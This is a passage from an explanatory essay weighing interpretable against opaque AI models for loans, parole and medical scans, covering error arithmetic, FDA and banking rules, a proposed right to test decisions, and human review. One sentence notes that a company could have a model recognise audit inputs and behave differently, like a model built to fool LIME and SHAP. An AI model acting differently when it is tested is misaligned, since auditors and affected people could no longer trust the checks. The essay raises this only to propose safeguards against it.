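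| Human | 1,000 | 500 (50 per cent of the errors) |

If nobody catches any of the opaque model's errors, the interpretable model matches it once people use its explanations to correct 200 of its 700 errors. If people catch 100 of the opaque model's errors, for instance by rerunning it on altered files, they need to correct 300 of the interpretable model's errors for the two to match.

How hard it is to correct 29 per cent of errors depends on whether people can spot them and have a reason to complain. A loan applicant knows whether she missed three payments and will complain if the bank's record is wrong, but few patients can check a reading of their own scan. People also complain only about errors that hurt them. If half of the interpretable model's 700 errors are loans to people who then default, no borrower will appeal against those. Applicants would then need to get 200 of the 350 wrongful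 refusals corrected, or 57 per cent.

The sum also gives every error the same weight, although a missed tumour is much worse than an unnecessary second scan, and it leaves out who is affected. Suppose 300 of the opaque model's 500 errors fall on a minority of 1,000 applicants, giving them an error rate of 30 per cent, compared with about 2 per cent for everyone else. An interpretable model that gets 7 per cent wrong in every group would make more errors overall, but only 70 of them would fall on the minority.

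The total also does not show whether a person can contest an error. When the opaque model wrongly refuses a customer, knowing that it is right 95 per cent of the time does not help her. If she could see that the bank had confused her with someone else, she could contest the refusal.

Error rates can be hard to establish. A bank learns which of its borrowers default, but never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. A parole board can't find out whether a prisoner it refused to release would have reoffended. A claimed error rate of 5 per cent is much easier to test for medical scans, because a biopsy or the later course of the illness often reveals the right answer.

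### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that medicine should generally prefer the 500 errors to the 700. Doctors already rely on treatments they can't explain. *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2022) repeats two of his examples. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieves pain, and they have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century although nobody is sure why it works.

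London adds that a plausible explanation can do harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy for breast cancer because they believed that removing more tissue would make the cancer less likely to return, until trials showed that this was false. He notes that about nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval. When causes are this poorly understood, he thinks careful testing is a better guide than theory. A less accurate model will miss diseases or send healthy people for more tests. He calls a blanket preference for simpler models "simply a lethal prejudice" unless someone shows that patients gain enough to make up for these errors.

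The comparison with drugs supports using an opaque model only if the model has passed similar tests. How lithium works matters less because trials and long experience have shown what the drug does. London accepts this and wants regulators to limit each system to the specific tasks for which its makers have proved it accurate. Before hospitals adopt a system, researchers should compare it with ordinary care in trials on new patients, and someone should keep checking it afterwards.

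One of London's examples shows how much the choice of test matters. Researchers trained a neural network to predict which pneumonia patients would die, and it rated patients with asthma as safer than average. They were safer in the records because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the ratings to decide whom to send home would have put asthma patients in danger. The researchers preferred a less accurate model that they could read and correct. London replies that the network was right about the risk of death under existing care, and that hospitals should use it only to predict that risk.

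He is right about the network, but a test on past records would not have revealed the problem, because those records contain the same misleading pattern. A trial with new patients might have revealed it, possibly after some had come to harm. Doctors who could read the model noticed it beforehand. Interpretability can therefore justify some loss of accuracy, even for someone who cares only about patients' health.

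Hatherley and colleagues raise a different objection, that a more accurate model doesn't necessarily make patients healthier, because a doctor has to decide what to do with its output. They cite research on *algorithm aversion*, the tendency to reject a program's advice even when following it would give better results. It is most common among experts, people who have seen the program make a mistake, and people who find the program opaque.

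In the 10,000-case example, suppose doctors follow the opaque model in half of the cases and rely on their own judgment in the rest. They would make 250 errors in the first half and 500 in the second. That total of 750 is more than the 700 they would make by always following the interpretable model.

This shows only that the less accurate model could be better for patients. In most of the studies Buijsman reviewed, explanations hardly changed how well people used a program's advice. A regulator would do better to test doctors with each system than to assume they will use the readable one well.

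### What American regulators ask of medical software

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, puts more weight on performance than on explanation. In its draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), the FDA asks makers to test a model on data independent of its training data and to set the criteria for success in advance. It also asks them to report results separately by factors such as sex, age, race, ethnicity, hospital and brand of equipment, partly because complex models are opaque. A model may have learned to use an irrelevant feature that happened to accompany the disease in its training data, and people may be unable to see this directly when the model is complex.

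For software that helps doctors interpret medical images, the main evidence usually comes from a *reader study*, which compares how well doctors interpret images with and without the software. This largely answers the objection about doctors who ignore good advice, because it measures the doctor and the program together. But a more accurate reading doesn't always lead to better treatment, so a reader study provides weaker evidence than a trial that follows patients' health.

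A medical device can have much less evidence behind it than a drug. One common route to the American market, called 510(k), requires the maker to show that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Software with AI can count as equivalent to a device without it if, among other conditions, both have the same intended use and the AI raises no different questions of safety and effectiveness.

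Monitoring is also weaker than London's argument requires. The draft warns that a model's performance may decline as patients, diseases or equipment change, and that users may not notice. Yet the FDA generally doesn't require makers of 510(k) devices to submit a monitoring plan. Makers must report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions, but a gradual rise in missed tumours might not look like a malfunction to any one hospital.

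The guidance is not binding. In April 2026 an FDA official said the agency still planned to issue a final version, according to the trade publication MedTech Dive. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) lists AI among the agency's priorities for fiscal year 2027. The FDA did issue final guidance in August 2025 on plans for changing a model after approval, as Yoo (2025) reports in *FDA final guidance on PCCP*.

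The FDA sets binding conditions through orders that each cover one type of device. On 30 November 2026 it published one for software that analyses pictures from a camera the patient swallows. The Priority Review's *FDA actions, week of November 30, 2026* (2026) describes controls against risks such as algorithm failure and false positives.

London's approach works best for software like this, which has one task that researchers can test. A language model that answers any medical question is not limited to one task. In an August discussion paper, the FDA (2026) asked the public how to evaluate generative AI devices before sale and monitor them afterwards. One idea is a "competency-based approach", according to RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*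 that groups representing hospitals and doctors want the makers to be responsible for safety and performance. The groups argue that the makers are best equipped to evaluate these tools.

### Why complex models fail banking rules

Banks have had to manage the risks of their models since long before they used neural networks. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues examined the official guidelines for this in a September 2025 paper for the Financial Stability Institute, part of the Bank for International Settlements in Basel. The paper gives their own views, and the bank has not adopted it as policy. They compared guidelines from Canada, Japan, the United Arab Emirates, Britain and the United States. Few of these mention explainability, but many of their requirements assume it:

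- Directors and senior managers should understand a model well enough to challenge it.
- The documentation should set out the model's theory, assumptions, logic and limits.
- Validators who did not build the model should judge whether it is conceptually sound.
- Under the American guidance, staff should be able to question the model's assumptions when its results make no sense.

A bank can document how it trained a neural network and how well the network performed in tests, but it can't write down the network's logic.

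Guidelines also apply more strictly to riskier models, and complexity counts as a risk. The models that are hardest to explain therefore require the most explanation, which Pérez-Cruz and colleagues call "somewhat ironic". Models from outside suppliers are also harder to explain. In a British survey, half of the financial firms said they only partly understood the AI they used because it came from someone else. The American guidance lets a bank rely more on testing such models from the outside, but the Emirati standards treat a supplier's model as unfit for use if the bank doesn't fully understand it. CDBF's *Explainability of an AI system*, a Swiss commentary on the paper by Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, concludes that applying such guidelines strictly would in effect prohibit the most advanced models.

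Pérez-Cruz and colleagues propose to match the demand for explanation to the risk of each use. Developers who want a complex model would have to justify it by comparing it with simpler ones under widely different conditions. If it did "unambiguously and significantly better" but fell somewhat short of the explainability standard, the supervisor could grant a waiver. In return, the bank would have to accept safeguards such as:

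- frequent tests, some by outsiders, of whether the model's results are stable and repeatable;
- constant monitoring of its results;
- tighter control of data and more human oversight;
- *circuit breakers*, which stop the model automatically in extreme or unexpected conditions.

For the most important uses, the bank would also have to be ready to withdraw the model quickly if it found a serious flaw.

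They are more cautious about models that calculate how much capital a bank must hold to absorb losses. Supervisors could allow complex models only for certain kinds of risk, or set a stricter *output floor*. This floor limits how far a bank's own model can reduce the requirement, and it works even if nobody understands the model. For example, if the standard formula requires $100 million and the floor is 80 per cent, the bank must hold at least $80 million, however low its model's estimate is.

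The waiver covers only models whose lack of explainability is "limited", so it would help fewer banks than it seems to. CDBF warns that the meaning of "limited" is unclear. A large language model would probably not qualify, while a moderately complex credit model might. The Swiss commentary advises banks to set their own thresholds for each category of risk and to document every exemption. The Swiss financial regulator, FINMA, had already told banks in December 2024 that explainability was one of its main concerns.

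Most of these safeguards also protect the bank and its depositors more than its customers. A circuit breaker might stop a model that suddenly refused everyone, but it would not catch a single refusal caused by a mistake in an applicant's file. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues recognise that existing guidelines include little about duties to customers. They want the guidelines to cover simple explanations and ways to complain.

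### A right to test the system

A customer who complains needs evidence, but a bank that selects its own explanation can leave out whatever would help her. In *Beyond Explanation* (2026), the independent researcher Matthew Stewart therefore proposes *evidentiary rights*, which would let people check a decision for themselves. The main one is the right to test the system. After a refusal, a person would have 30 days to request access, and could then submit up to 50 altered versions of her file and see the score for each. The company would have to use the same version of the model it had used to refuse her, but would not have to reveal the model's weights or training data.

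In Stewart's example, a hiring program scores Maria, who is 58, at 0.42, below the pass mark of 0.60. When she changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011, her score rises to 0.71. The employer must then explain why the year should matter. It may have a legitimate explanation, because a later graduation year can also suggest more recent training. Stewart therefore treats the result as grounds for an appeal to an independent person.

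Stewart gives three reasons for applying this right to algorithms in particular. An algorithm applies the same rule to thousands of people, so its patterns are easier to verify. Unlike a human decision-maker, a program cannot testify or be cross-examined. And a numerical score allows more exact tests than a human judgment usually does.

The choice blindness experiments weaken the point about cross-examination, because they show that people can sincerely defend a choice they never made. The other reasons are good. A bank can rerun a model but can't rerun a loan officer's decision, so a right to test sets a higher standard for the machine, but one the bank can meet.

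Stewart also analysed 168 legal and regulatory cases from 2012 to 2025. In the cases that had ended, people with at least some access to evidence about the system succeeded in 101 out of 109. Those without access succeeded in 1 out of 11, or 1 out of 13 by another count in the same paper. Four of the people without access had received detailed explanations, and all four lost.

These figures don't show that people win because they have access to evidence. Lawyers avoid cases they can't prove, and people with strong cases are more likely to obtain evidence, as Stewart acknowledges. One researcher classified every case, and in borderline ones he counted people as having partial access if they could make a specific, testable claim about the system. People with strong cases can often do that anyway. The figures do suggest that a good explanation is of limited use to someone who can't check it.

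A company could also cheat by recognising the test files and treating them differently, much as the model built to fool LIME and SHAP did. Stewart proposes unannounced inspections and penalties like those for cheating on car emissions tests. For people who don't know what to test, the company would run a standard set of changes and send a plain-language report.

Even honest tests of single decisions can miss problems in the system as a whole. Smith (2025), in *If transparency is the solution, are we really addressing the problems*, observes that explaining why one person was denied benefits may not reveal bias throughout the data or the influence of private suppliers. She calls for public monitoring of the whole system. Stewart likewise presents individual testing as an addition to audits, since a single applicant can't see everyone else's results.

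### What a human reviewer can add

Many rules rely on a person to catch the machine's mistakes, but this can fail. In the 10,000 cases, errors rise from 500 to 1,000 if the human reviewer replaces every result with her own judgment, and stay at 500 if she approves everything. She reduces errors only if she can tell which decisions to overrule.

That is hard when most decisions are right. Even if she catches half of the model's 500 errors, which is a good result, she will do more harm than good if she overturns more than 250 of the 9,500 correct decisions, or about 2.6 per cent.

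The available evidence suggests that people often misjudge how much to trust a program. In the experiments that Buijsman describes, people checking hotel reviews trusted an accurate program too little, and recruiters apparently trusted one too much. Hatherley and colleagues cite a systematic review that describes combining human and machine decisions as one of the field's most persistent problems. Human review may still be useful, but given this evidence, a regulator shouldn't count it as a safeguard until someone has measured how well it works.

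A low rate of overruling doesn't show whether a reviewer is careless. If the model is right 95 per cent of the time, a perfect reviewer would agree with it 95 per cent of the time. To find out whether she is paying attention, the bank could add files with known errors to her work and count how many she catches. Researchers test radiologists in a similar way in reader studies, using scans for which they already know the right answer.

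Review is more promising when it concentrates on cases likely to be wrong. Suppose 500 people appeal against the opaque model's decisions, and the model was wrong in 150 of those cases. A reviewer who judges 90 per cent of the appeals correctly will fix 135 errors and create 35 new ones, which lowers the total number of errors from 500 to 400. The gain will be smaller if the reviewer also struggles with the cases the model finds difficult, and larger if appeals bring new evidence, such as payslips that the model never received.

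Explanations help people decide whether to appeal, even if they don't improve the reviewer's judgment. If people don't know why they were refused, the 500 appeals will include fewer of the real errors.

### A loan, a parole decision and a scan

The options would permit very different systems for the three decisions.

| Position | Loan | Parole | Scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbid opaque models | A scorecard or other readable model | A readable risk score, or the board alone | A radiologist without opaque software |
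| Explain as far as feasible | Any model, with whatever reasons the bank can find | Any model, with whatever factors the state can identify | Any model, perhaps with suspicious areas marked |
| Accept proof of performance | An opaque model that predicts default better | An opaque model that predicts reoffending better | Opaque software that improves radiologists' readings |
| Grant a right to test | Any model the applicant can test | Any model the prisoner or his lawyer can test | Any model the patient's doctor can test |
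| Require human review | Any model, if an officer reconsiders refusals | Any model, if the board makes the decision | Any model, if a radiologist checks the result |

In the loan example, banning opaque models would do little harm where a readable model predicts about as well. Where it doesn't, the bank could be allowed to use a neural network if it first proves that the network is more accurate and then lets applicants test it. Suppose the woman in the earlier example finds that the bank recorded her three missed payments by mistake. If she corrected her file and ran the network again, her score would rise from 0.73 to 0.89, above the 0.80 she needed. If one of the missed payments was genuine, her score would rise only to 0.75, and she would know that the bank would have refused her even without the mistake.

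A rule that requires only feasible explanations, like South Korea's, would protect her least, because the bank could comply by giving her a list of factors she could not check.

Parole is the best candidate for a ban on black-box models. The best interpretable models in the Broward County and Kentucky comparison were almost as accurate as the black boxes, so the state would lose little accuracy. The evidence of performance is also one-sided, because the records show which released prisoners reoffended but not which of those kept in prison would have stayed out of trouble. Prisoners also can't take their cases to another parole board the way borrowers can try another bank.

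Stewart discusses Eric Loomis, a defendant in Wisconsin whose judge used a COMPAS risk score in sentencing. Loomis could not find out how the program had weighted the information about him, but the state's Supreme Court upheld its use in 2016. If the score had come from a published table of points, he could have checked the sum himself. A right to test the program would also have helped him, though less simply.

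Banning opaque models would not make the parole board's decisions easier to understand. The magistrates in Harris County, who used no neural network, often disagreed about similar defendants. A state that adopts the ban should therefore also publish enough about the board's decisions for outsiders to compare them, because it may otherwise be replacing a model that researchers can test with officials whose decisions nobody checks.

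A ban would do the most damage in scan reading. With the hypothetical figures, going back to radiologists alone would add 500 errors in every 10,000 scans. A patient can benefit more from a second reading or a biopsy than from an account of which pixels mattered. Proof of performance suits this decision best, provided the test includes the radiologists who will use the software and patients like those they treat. The hospital also has to repeat the test when it buys a new scanner or the maker updates the model, since either change could make the original result out of date.
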